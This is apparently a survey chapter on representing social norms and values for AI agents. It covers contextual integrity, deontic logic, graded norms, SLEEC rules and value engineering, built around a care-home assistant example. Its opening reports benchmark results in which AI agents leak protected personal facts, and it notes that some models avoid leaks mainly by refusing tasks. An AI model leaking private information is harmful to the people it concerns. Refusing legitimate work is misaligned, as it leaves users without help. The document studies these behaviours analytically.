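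The agents completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of the tasks, but they leaked at least one protected fact in 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework) of tasks. The framework also made a difference, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. When each agent attempted every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, which matters for an assistant that gives a report every night.

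These figures come from a stress test, and everyday rates are probably lower. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that could stand on its own, and kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. They also didn't show the agents the privacy rules. But all 12 agents faced the same tasks, so the large differences between them are still informative.

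An earlier test, *Capable but Careless* (2026), also found that an agent's competence at a task is a poor guide to its discretion. Among the more capable of its 15 agents, leakage ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding refused tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7% of tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 kept its leakage fairly low mainly by refusing. A care-home assistant that refused to talk to relatives would leak nothing to them, but it would be useless to the family.

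In AgentCIScope, how much the agents leaked depended heavily on the kind of information. On average, they leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they were supposed to protect, but 17.1% of the credit-card details. They were also more careful with health data than with most other information. An assistant with these habits might not tell the daughter about the pill, but might mention that her mother would rather not have visitors. The agents may be judging mainly by how sensitive a fact looks, and paying too little attention to who will receive it. Nissenbaum makes the same criticism of privacy rules based on sensitivity alone.

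### What people expect from a relationship

Roles also shape the help, payment, obedience and affection people expect from each other. Earp and colleagues describe these expectations with their relational norms model, in which relationships serve four functions. Care means meeting the other person's needs without expecting repayment. Transaction means exchanging benefits fairly. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic partnership. A society expects each type of relationship to serve some of these functions, to varying degrees, and not others. For example, people judge a parent who doesn't feed a hungry child more harshly than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay, because they expect care from a parent, while the owner's relationship with customers is mainly transactional.

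Experiments support the model for relationships between humans. In earlier studies, Earp and colleagues measured how strongly people in a US sample expected each function from various relationships, then used the results to predict moral judgements that had played no part in building the model. These predictions were better than ones based on genetic relatedness, social closeness or how much the two people depended on each other. People may not judge machines the same way, though, and expectations of relationships vary between cultures and over time. Doctors, for example, used to have much more authority over their patients' decisions than they do now.

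The model helps explain the case of the chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness. People expect a counsellor to help with loneliness, so a counselling chatbot that changes the subject fails to provide the help its role calls for. Earp and colleagues expect its user to be angry and perhaps complain to customer support. People expect a maths tutor to teach, so if a tutoring chatbot changed the subject, the same user might instead feel embarrassed about having said too much.

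A person's relationship with an AI system usually also involves the company that provides the system. Earp and colleagues compare this to hiring a nanny, who has one relationship with the child and another with the parents who pay. If the parents had to dismiss the nanny, they would normally still care how the child coped. A provider has no such built-in concern for its users, though it has an interest in keeping them engaged. It can also change the relationship suddenly. After an update to the companion app Replika, the chatbots stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users said this had harmed them. Providers have less control over models that people run on their own computers.

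The care home's records should therefore include the provider as a role with its own norms. If the provider keeps the assistant's conversations, the resident's confession has already reached a recipient she may not have thought of, whereas she can see who is listening when she talks to a nurse.

### Standards instead of preferences

The relational norms model describes what people expect without claiming that those expectations are right. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system ought to follow standards suited to its social role. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and they oppose a common approach to it, which aims to satisfy the preferences of a user or of people in general.

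Their first objection to using one person's preferences is that preferences are often incomplete. The resident may have no settled view on how to trade her independence against her health. Preferences also change, sometimes because a person has learned something and sometimes for no good reason, and social pressure can shape them in ways that harm the person. When her preferences conflict or shift, an assistant instructed to satisfy them can't tell from that instruction which ones to satisfy.

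Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already rely on standards more than they admit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate higher. The raters usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would personally like to receive, so their choices are evidence about a standard for assistants.

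With several people, the preference-based approach has to combine their wishes. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a formula for this. Suppose that the AI and all the people involved satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does. Its measure of how good an outcome *x* is must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

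U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights are the same for every outcome. Suppose that telling the daughter about the pill is worth +5 to her, 0 to the nurse and −4 to the resident, while saying nothing is worth 0 to everyone. With equal weights, telling the daughter scores +1, so the assistant should tell her. Giving the resident any weight above 1.25 would reverse the result, but the same weight would also give the resident extra influence over matters that don't concern her, such as where her daughter parks. A standard based on roles can give the resident control over information about her medicines without giving her a special say about parking.

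One could defend the formula by counting the resident's loss as −10, since the information is about her own body. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that benefits and losses can sometimes be compared between people, but they argue that each comparison needs a moral justification that the theory of rational choice can't provide. Here, the reason for giving her loss so much weight is largely that the information is hers, which the role-based standard already recognises.

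One proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision instead of making it for them. It considers the person's deeper values as well as their immediate request, and it respects other people. In the case of the resident who skipped her pill, the assistant might tell her what it knows about missing that pill, ask why she skipped it, and offer to help her raise it with the nurse. The ideal gives less guidance on what to do if she still says no.

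Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected by an AI system should negotiate its standards, and different systems will need different standards. They argue that people can agree on rules for an assistant more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Negotiation takes time, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use faster methods to approximate the agreement a fair process would produce.

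### Can a machine fill a human role?

Human roles may depend on traits that machines lack. Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems have no feelings or welfare, so an AI friend can't care about someone for their own sake or need anything from them as a human friend would. They also note the widespread view that AI systems are not moral agents and can't take responsibility for what they do. This matters whether an AI is the subordinate or the superior. People expect a good subordinate to refuse an unethical order and answer for the decision. A superior that can't take responsibility may have no more real authority than a small child ordering her older siblings about.

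This is a good reason not to give an AI system a human role unchanged, but designers can write a new role for it. Reporting a missed dose requires accuracy and a working connection to the nurse, which software can have. Deciding to override a refusal requires someone who can be held responsible for the decision, so the home can use the qualification field to reserve that power for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal allows for new roles, since it calls for standards that suit each system's function. Earp and colleagues also think paid professional roles carry over to AI more easily than friendship. People can value a nurse's help while knowing that it depends on her being paid.

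Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma in how AI companions present themselves. Frequent reminders that the system doesn't really care may upset users, but without them, users may disclose more than they otherwise would. If the resident confided in the assistant because it talked like a friend, she would feel betrayed to learn that its role record includes a duty to report. The assistant could avoid much of this by telling her early what it has to pass to the nurses, even if she then tells it less.

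### What if the roles are unfair?

A system that follows existing roles may also preserve their injustices. Nissenbaum's theory initially favours established norms, on the grounds that they represent a settled compromise between different interests. Nissenbaum acknowledges the criticism that many norms survive because they suit the powerful, and replies that we must also assess whose interests established norms serve and whether they promote the purposes of the setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept that many social norms are oppressive. They favour a demanding view of fairness, which requires an AI system's standards to be justifiable to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A custom of telling relatives everything would probably fail this test, because the resident could reasonably reject it.

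The model itself can also introduce unfairness. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes stakeholders, who have an interest in how a system works, from principals, who also make decisions in it. In its example of transferring patients, nurses and physicians are principals, but the patient generally is not. If the care home's designers treated the resident the same way, she would appear in the records only as someone the information is about. They can give her a formal say by making her the object of some norms, with the power to consent and to release the assistant.

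These replies work only if the negotiation is fair, which is hard to arrange in a care home. Some residents have dementia, and the manager who buys the system has far more influence over it than the residents do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two ways to proceed when people can't agree. One is to let each party run its own AI system, but that works only where one party's system has little effect on the others, and here a disclosure to the daughter affects the resident directly. The other is to use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but if the provider or the manager alone works out what the residents would accept, the residents are no better represented than before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that technical work can't solve this, and call for institutions in which the people affected can negotiate freely. A modest start for the care home would be to let residents, or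 advocates for those who can't take part, approve the assistant's role record before it is used.

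## Representing norms that hold only in some contexts

The care home's records state each norm in words, under headings such as "condition" and "action". People can read these records, but a program has to work out what the norms require at ten past ten, when the handover has ended and the assistant has left something out of its report. To do that, it needs a notation with exact rules for drawing conclusions.

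### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that studies what follows from notions such as "obligatory", "forbidden" and "permissible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also lists "optional" and "beyond the call of duty". Deontic operators mark an action's status. O(A) means that action A is obligatory, F(A) that it is forbidden, and P(A) that it is permitted. F and P can both be defined using O. A is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, so F(A) is the same as O(¬A), where ¬ means "not". A is permitted if it isn't forbidden. It is optional if neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory.

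These operators don't mention context, so they can't express that hitting someone is fine in a boxing match but not in daily life, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity*. The obvious remedy is a conditional, C → O(A), meaning that if the context is C, then A is obligatory. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) represents the norms of a library this way. If someone is in the library, they must be quiet, may read and must not yell.

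### Chisholm's puzzle

In elementary logic, "if C, then B" is false only when C is true and B is false, so it is true whenever C is false. Since the care home's lounge is not a cinema, "if the lounge is a cinema, the assistant ought to shout" counts as true. This is harmless as long as the agent uses only norms whose context holds, but it causes problems once somebody has broken a duty.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays anyway. Four statements seem to be true:

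1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you don't apologise.
3. If you don't keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You don't keep your promise.

These four sensible, everyday statements contradict each other in standard deontic logic. Let *k* stand for keeping the promise and *a* for apologising. The statements become O(k), O(k → ¬a), ¬k → O(a) and ¬k. The first two imply that you ought not to apologise, O(¬a), and the last two imply that you ought to, O(a). Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out such a pair.

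Dropping the axiom doesn't help much. The agent would still face a dilemma that isn't in the story, and in logics of this family a single dilemma makes every action both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting the second statement as k → O(¬a) removes the contradiction, but the statement is then true merely because you break your promise. "If you keep your promise, you ought to burn her house down" would be true for the same reason.

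One of the most popular solutions is to drop the conditional arrow and use a two-place operator, O(A/C), which means "A is obligatory given C". This operator is primitive, rather than a combination of "if" and "ought". The duty not to apologise given a kept promise is then consistent with the duty to apologise given a broken one, because they concern different circumstances.

Some philosophers hold that the second duty takes effect only when you can no longer keep the promise, not merely because you will in fact break it. On Wednesday you may have decided to stay at home on Friday, but you still ought to go. An agent that overlooked this could escape any duty by deciding not to fulfil it, so agents have to keep track of time as well as context.

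### Six properties of human norms

Malle and colleagues also find the arrow unsuitable, but they start from how people hold norms in mind. They list six properties that an agent's representation has to accommodate.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Several types | A norm prescribes, prohibits or permits an action |
| Context sensitivity | Features of a context activate the norms that apply there |
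| Prevalence | Enough of the community follows the norm, and members know this |
| Graded demand | People require some norms of each other more strongly than others |
| Conflict resolution by demand | If every option breaks some norm, breaking a weaker one costs less |
| Structure | The norms of a context form a network, with strong or widely shared ones at its core |

An early estimate of context sensitivity found that 95% of norms belonged to a single scene, but it covered only prescriptions (what people are supposed to do). The figure was lower in a fuller study, *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, in which Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of everyday places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. They asked what one is supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there, and took the ten most frequently named norms of each type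 for each of eight scenes. They found that 87.5% of the prescriptions were unique to one scene, but only 48.8% of the prohibitions were.

Even 87.5% is probably too high an estimate of the share of norms that hold in only one place. In a second experiment, people saw actions one at a time and judged whether each norm applied. They said yes to about half of the prescriptions that had come from other scenes. Nobody comes up with "listen" as a rule for the jogging path, but some people will agree to it if asked. For an agent, the norms a scene brings to mind are therefore a good starting point but not a complete list.

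The prevalence figures need similar care. The eight most-named norms for a scene ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These are the shares of participants who thought of each norm, not of people who follow it, so even a norm that one person in five mentions may have nearly everyone's support. In data from Sarathy and colleagues, only 32% of participants listed using computers among the things one may do in a library. When other participants judged that action and six more from the same list, they accepted them 99% of the time.

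People also seem to process prescriptions and prohibitions differently. In the second 2021 experiment, people took about 1.09 seconds to confirm a prescription that belonged to the scene and 1.33 seconds to confirm one from a different scene, perhaps because the picture had already activated the first. They were no faster to confirm prohibitions that belonged to the scene. Malle and colleagues suggest that people recall a prohibition only when they consider the prohibited action. Recalling the prohibition on murder every time one walked onto a beach would waste effort.

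A planner can use the same division of labour. In the design that Malle and colleagues propose, prescriptions create goals whose priority depends on how strongly the community demands them. Permissions leave existing goals in place, and prohibitions stop plans that would violate them. Before the agent pursues a new goal, it can compare the goal with the short list of prescriptions for the context and ask for clarification if it finds no match. When the resident's daughter phones, for instance, telling her about the pill is not on the assistant's list, so the assistant has reason to check before answering.

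### From three categories to a scale

Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), a relation between an action A and a context C that can take any value from 0 to 1. Zero means that the action is forbidden, 0.5 that it is optional and 1 that it is prescribed. The values in between represent degrees of normative demand, which the classical operators can't express. With those operators, an obligation is written O(A) whether A is paying for one's coffee or saying thank you for it.

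People distinguish such degrees and largely agree on the words for them. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle ran four studies in which English speakers ranked or rated terms such as "expected" and "frowned upon". In the last study, 190 people imagined learning the norms of a new community and rated, from 1 to 11, how strongly each term implied that the community wanted or opposed an action. Five terms for wanted actions had clearly different ratings from one another, as did five terms for opposed actions. The right-hand column below converts the ratings to the 0-to-1 scale, but only as an illustration, because nobody has shown that the steps between the terms are equal.

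| Term | Mean rating (1–11) | Illustrative value of D |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 10.30 | 0.97 |
| Expected | 8.87 | 0.89 |
| Called for | 7.31 | 0.82 |
| Encouraged | 6.31 | 0.77 |
| Suggested | 5.36 | 0.72 |
| Frowned upon | 4.25 | 0.34 |
| Objectionable | 5.89 | 0.26 |
| Unacceptable | 7.31 | 0.18 |
| Barred | 9.47 | 0.08 |
| Forbidden | 10.58 | 0.02 |

A scale like this would let an agent turn a colleague's instruction into a number. If the manager tells the assistant that reporting a missed dose is "expected", the assistant can store about 0.9. But participants rated the words without any particular action attached, and Malle doesn't know whether "unacceptable" means the same for a rude remark as for an injury.

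Malle and colleagues put an interval around the value to express prevalence. Suppose that half of the care home's staff think the assistant must report every missed dose, and the other half think it must never report one against a resident's wishes. The average is 0.5, which on this scale means "optional", though none of the staff think so. A wide interval, say from 0.1 to 0.9, would at least let the assistant detect that the staff disagree.

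Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an interval between 0 and 1, whose width reflects how much evidence the agent has. "One must be quiet in the library" might have the interval 0.9 to 1, whereas "talking is forbidden in the library" might have 0.3 to 0.6, because the evidence is mixed and thin. A wide interval can therefore mean either that the agent has seen too little or that people disagree. An assistant that started work yesterday will have wide intervals for everything. It should ask more people, and the intervals should narrow as it learns. If a question really divides the staff, its interval should stay wide however long the assistant watches, and the assistant should ask the manager to decide.

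It seems better to store separate numbers for how strongly people demand the norm, what share of them follow it, and how much evidence there is for each. Malle and colleagues note that strong demand sometimes lingers after people have begun to ignore a norm, and that many people may follow a weakly demanded norm because it benefits them. For example, all the nurses might insist that refusals go into the record at once, even if hardly any of them do it on busy nights. If the assistant had only one number for this norm, it would either underestimate how seriously the nurses take it or expect records that don't exist. Estimating these numbers from what people say and do is a learning problem.

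### From activation to repair

This example follows one norm over an evening, with invented times and values. The assistant stores D(tell the nurse about a missed dose, handover) = 0.9, with a ten-minute limit. It also stores a norm that applies if it fails to do this: D(call the nurse and correct the report, the ten minutes are over and the nurse doesn't know) = 0.95.

At 22:00 the assistant judges that a handover has begun. This activates the first norm, which becomes a goal. For the next ten minutes the norm is pending, neither fulfilled nor violated. Even if the assistant has already planned a report that leaves out the pill, it must still mention the pill and doesn't yet have a duty to call later. If it tells the nurse about the pill at 22:04, it has fulfilled the norm and can drop the goal.

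If the assistant has said nothing by 22:10, it has violated the norm, and the second norm takes effect. It calls the nurse at 22:15 and says that its report left out a missed dose. The call repairs some of the damage, but the assistant has still violated the first norm. The log should show both the violation and the call, so that the home can find out how often this happens.

Suppose instead that the resident changes her mind and tells the nurse about the pill herself at 21:50. The duty to report then lapses, and the assistant has nothing to make up for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes violating an obligation from defeating it, and criticises a proposed solution to Chisholm's puzzle for blurring the two. The solution treats the duty to apologise as an exception that overrides the duty not to apologise, when you actually had a duty and broke it. An assistant that treated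 its own silence as an exception would see no reason to call the nurse back.

### SLEEC rules

Numbers and operators don't record where the norms come from or who has checked them. One answer is for people to write the norms by hand in a restricted language that software can analyse. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a process for this in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. The rules are called SLEEC rules, after the initials of the five kinds of norm.

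The process begins with a list of what the agent can perceive and do. Then a group that should include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users chooses the principles that matter for this agent, such as respect for autonomy. A principle is too vague to program, so they look for a concrete proxy. For autonomy, this might be the user's assent. They match the proxy to a capability, in this case recognising a spoken yes or no, and write a rule that uses it. If the agent lacks a capability that a rule needs, they add it. If they can't find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, they cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

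A SLEEC rule has a trigger, an optional condition, a response and usually a time limit. Any number of defeaters can follow, each of which begins with "unless" and may give a different response. If several defeaters apply, the outermost one, which was added last, takes precedence. If that defeater gives no response, the rule doesn't apply.

The running example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, for instance by fetching ingredients for a pasta dish. Researchers worked out its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Its rules include one about falls and one about smoke.

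| Part of the rule | Smoke | Fall, first version | Fall, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | The smoke alarm goes off | Someone is on the floor | Someone is on the floor |
| Then | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | Call emergency support within 4 minutes |
| Unless | (no defeater) | The person doesn't assent | The person is responsive and doesn't assent |
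| In that case | | Don't call for 4 minutes | Don't call for 1 minute |

The first version of the fall rule looks reasonable, and it contains two mistakes that automated checks can find.

One way to check the rules is to translate them into a formal language for describing processes over time. A program called a model checker then goes through the possible sequences of events and compares the rules in pairs. It looks for conflicts, where no agent could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. For example, if the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because the smoke rule always allows two minutes to call.

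Another check translates the whole set of rules into logic, along with lists of what the robot must be able to do and what must never happen. It can then find rule sets that are too restrictive or that fail to prevent a listed harm. The fall rule was too restrictive because an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never have called for help for them. The revised rule requires assent only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new capability to check this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and noticing whether the person answers.

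The first of these repairs has a drawback that Calinescu and colleagues don't discuss. The revised rule protects a fully conscious user who says no from an unwanted call for only one minute instead of four. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids the call. An exception for fire would have resolved the conflict and kept the full four minutes. The checker can prove that either repair removes the conflict, but only people can judge which one respects the user more.

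Developers can also check a design for the robot against the rules before building it. In one example, the engineers had let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification tool produced a sequence of events in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls and takes five minutes to call instead of four.

### The pill as a rule

In the same notation, the care home's norm about missed doses might look like the invented rule below. Names that begin with a capital are events, and the others are facts the assistant can look up.

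```
when HandoverStarts and doseMissed
  then TellNurse within 10 minutes
unless (residentObjects and listedAsSafeToMiss)
  then AskNurseToVisit within 10 minutes
unless nurseAlreadyKnows
```

If the resident objects and the prescriber has listed the pill as safe to miss, the assistant asks the nurse to look in on her without mentioning the pill. If the pill isn't listed, the assistant tells the nurse about it. If the nurse already knows, the rule doesn't apply. The condition is "residentObjects" rather than "the resident hasn't agreed" because the second would also cover a resident who is asleep, repeating the mistake in ALMI's fall rule.

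Suppose somebody adds a rule that the assistant must not tell the nurse for 12 hours after a resident asks for secrecy. At 21:30, a resident asks for secrecy about a pill that isn't safe to miss, and the handover starts at 22:00. One rule requires the assistant to tell the nurse by 22:10, and the other forbids it until 9:30 the next morning. A checker would report the conflict and the events that lead to it, so the home could settle it in advance instead of leaving the assistant to weigh the two norms when it happens. A third rule with the same exceptions but a 30-minute limit would be redundant.

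A worse flaw in the rule is that a report that leaves out the pill gives the nurse a false impression, which asking her to visit doesn't correct. A checker would find this flaw only if the home listed "the nurse wrongly believes that a resident took her medicine" among the things that must never happen, and gave the assistant some way of representing what the nurse believes.

### What hand-written rules do well, and what they miss

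A nurse or a resident's advocate can read the pill rule, object to the ten minutes and have them changed. That is hard to do with a norm that a neural network has learned from examples. Separate software can also use the rules as guardrails while the agent is running, checking its decisions and blocking those that break a rule. The home can then change a rule without retraining the agent. A committee could easily miss mistakes like those in the fall rule, since each rule makes sense by itself.

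Calinescu and colleagues go further and call their approach the only way to ensure that an agent acts as a person following the relevant norms would. This claim is too strong, because a proof about rules and a model of the robot holds only as far as the robot's perception is accurate. If the robot mishears "no" as "yes", it can follow every rule and still call an ambulance against the user's will. The three rules published for ALMI show that the checks work, but not how well they would work on several hundred rules, or whether users would find the resulting robot more considerate.

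Rules also cannot cover what nobody thought to write down. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can say what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they have no agreed test for when a set of rules is good enough. The customs of a particular user or care home may not be known until the agent is already working there. A robot's sensors update many times a second, whereas consent may last for days or weeks, so somebody has to decide whether a resident's objection on Monday still counts on Thursday.

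SLEEC rules in this form also have no degrees of strength. "Knock before you enter" and "report a missed dose" have equal force unless a defeater ranks one above the other, and the rule writers have to foresee each conflict to write its defeater. D(A, C) ranks norms that nobody has compared, but it gives no reasons or deadlines. An agent could use both, with written rules for matters already settled in the home and graded norms for the rest.

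Neither notation records why a norm exists. In the pill rule, "listed as safe to miss" is written as a simple fact, though it reflects someone's decision about how much risk to a resident's health is acceptable for the sake of her privacy. If the list is out of date or doesn't yet include a new pill, the assistant can't tell from the rule what the list was meant to protect.

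## Representing values and using them to judge norms

An engineer could add a tag to the pill rule, such as "serves: privacy", to record what the list of safe pills protects. The tag would help a person reading the rule, but it would be almost useless to the program that runs it. If the tag were "X17" instead, the program would still report the same pills to the same people. The program couldn't use the tag to determine whether a different rule would protect privacy better.

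In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) criticise much of the earlier work on moral machines, in which programmers attached values as labels to particular actions or plans. An action counts as "fair" only because a programmer labelled it that way, so the agent has no basis for judging an action that nobody has labelled.

A label such as "fairness" gives a language model more to go on, because the model has learned a great deal about how people use the word. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that values written as plain text still give unreliable guidance. In its example, a student asks a system instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the concepts does some of both. The instruction doesn't specify how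 helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model has to interpret it each time, and nobody can verify in advance that its interpretations will be consistent.

### A value as a goal that changes with context

Montes and colleagues start from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which is widely used in psychology. It distinguishes ten values, which people rank by importance, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to support the same actions, and opposite values tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). The tenth value is hedonism. The resident's autonomy falls under self-direction and her health roughly under security, so the theory predicts the kind of conflict the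 skipped pill causes.

*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) supports the theory with findings from 82 countries. Individuals differed substantially in their priorities, but most groups ranked the values similarly on average. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) divides the circle more finely, into 19 values, and supports the division with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts between particular values, such as tradition and hedonism, as near-universal.

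For an agent, the most useful part of the theory is the idea that a value takes the form of a goal when it becomes relevant to a situation. Montes (2023), in a thesis also called *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, illustrates that people need values so they can act without calculating the consequences. Most people asked why they paid for their groceries will answer that it was the right thing to do, rather than reason that if they refused, others might copy them until society collapsed.

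Montes and colleagues propose that a value should keep the same name everywhere but have a different goal in each context. Grounding a value means stating the concrete, measurable goal it amounts to in a given context. For example, gender equality could mean equal pay and equal chances of promotion for equal work in the workplace, and an even split of the chores at home.

These goals can be partly met, since chores can be split more or less evenly. The proposal uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and gives each goal a threshold for what is good enough. For example, designers might measure economic equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. An agent that cares a lot about equality might object to any index above 0.2, while one that cares little might accept 0.6 (both numbers are invented).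 The threshold can also change with the context, since equality may matter more when dividing an inheritance than in a poker game.

### Scoring a norm by its outcomes

Montes and colleagues hold that a norm isn't moral in itself, but only to the extent that its effects agree with people's values. The thesis turns this into a formula for how well a set of norms N is aligned with a value v:

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(s)]

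Here s is the state of the world at the end of a period in which the norms apply. The function f_v expresses the goal as a score from −1 (the state goes strongly against the value) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (the state strongly promotes it). E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Montes uses "norm" for rules set by an authority, but the formula also works for customs if the agent can predict what happens when people follow them.

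In the thesis, Montes tested the method on a simulated society of 200 software agents with random starting wealth. At each step they pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is shared among them. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The norms set the tax rates, each wealth group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. Montes measured equality as 1 − 2 × the Gini index, and fairness as 2 × the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1. A search program looked for the norms that scored best after ten steps.

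| What the search maximised | Equality score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that maximised equality almost eliminated differences in wealth, but most of the evaders became the richest agents in the society. The last row is the best compromise in the sense that its lowest score is higher than that of any other row. Montes calls a set of values "compatible to degree d" under a given set of norms if every value scores at least d, so equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.74 under the norms in the last row.

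The signs of these scores can mislead. A fairness score of −0.28 means that 36% of evaders end up in the poorest fifth, compared with about 20% by chance if there were no norms (a score of −0.6). The norms therefore disadvantage evaders, even though the negative score seems to mean the opposite. An agent should compare a norm's score with the scores of the alternatives, including having no norm.

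Montes also measures how much each norm contributes, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. Under the norms that maximised equality, the tax rates contributed 0.50 of the improvement in equality and the fines only 0.01. Under the norms that maximised fairness, the fines contributed 0.42 of the improvement in fairness. An agent with this information can recommend changing one norm instead of rejecting the whole set.

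### Two rules for reporting missed pills

Suppose the care home is choosing between two rules for the assistant, "always report a missed pill" and "report critical medicines only". The numbers here are illustrative. The home defines health as the resident being no worse off the next morning, and autonomy as nobody telling the nurse against the resident's wishes. For each value, an outcome scores 1 if it meets the goal and −1 if it doesn't.

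If the assistant always reports, 5% of missed pills still leave a resident worse off, so the health score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Residents object to the report in 30% of cases and the assistant overrules them, so the autonomy score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the assistant reports only missed critical medicines, 10% of missed pills leave a resident worse off, but it overrules a resident in only 15% of cases.

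| Rule | Health (threshold 0.75) | Autonomy (threshold 0.6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report | 0.9 | 0.4 | Fails on autonomy |
| Report critical medicines only | 0.8 | 0.7 | Passes |

A weighted average could give a different answer. If the home gave health more than three times the weight of autonomy, "always report" would win, because its extra health would make up for the lost autonomy. Thresholds prevent this trade-off once a value falls below its minimum. However, strict cutoffs can reject both rules, as a health threshold of 0.85 would here, and the method by itself wouldn't determine which threshold to relax.

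The result also depends on predicting how people will react. Suppose residents learn that the assistant reports everything, and so stop mentioning a fifth of their missed pills. If half of those unmentioned misses leave a resident worse off, the share of all missed pills that do so rises from 5% to 14%. The health score of "always report" then falls to 0.72, and the strictest reporting rule fails on health too. In the tax simulation, the agents never changed their behaviour in response to the norms. A later part of the thesis uses game theory to predict what self-interested agents would do, but someone still has to estimate what each resident wants.

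### Criticising a norm that people enforce

An agent that scores norms this way can recognise that a norm is both firmly established and bad. For example, the staff customarily tell relatives whatever they ask. The assistant might store a normative demand of 0.8 for this custom, because the staff insist on it, and an autonomy score of −0.4, because residents often object to what relatives learn (both numbers are invented). It can use the normative demand to predict how the staff will react if it keeps something from the daughter. The low autonomy score gives it a reason to ask the manager to change the custom, and it can point to the outcomes that produced that score. It can also score alternatives, such as telling relatives only what the resident has agreed to share.

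Montes and colleagues want agents to propose norms themselves and agree on them through voting, argument or negotiation. They would also let an agent use its values when deciding whether to break a norm, which is much riskier than letting it criticise one.

This kind of criticism is only as independent as the goals it uses. For example, the old Dutch norm that women stayed at home with the children scores very badly if the community grounds gender equality as an even split of paid work and chores. The same norm scores very well if the community judges it only on family security, grounded as having a parent at home all day. An agent that took all its goals from the norm's supporters would therefore conclude that the norm was excellent.

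### Who decides what a value means?

In Montes and colleagues' proposal, the people who build an agent decide what its values mean, and the proposal leaves open whom they should consult. This keeps humans in control, but it also lets them define a value too narrowly. In the tax simulation, "fairness" means only that evaders end up poor. The poorest fifth has 40 members and there are ten evaders, so it always includes at least 30 law-abiding agents, whom the fairness score does not count. Montes notes that the norms with the best fairness score also impoverished many agents who had paid their taxes.

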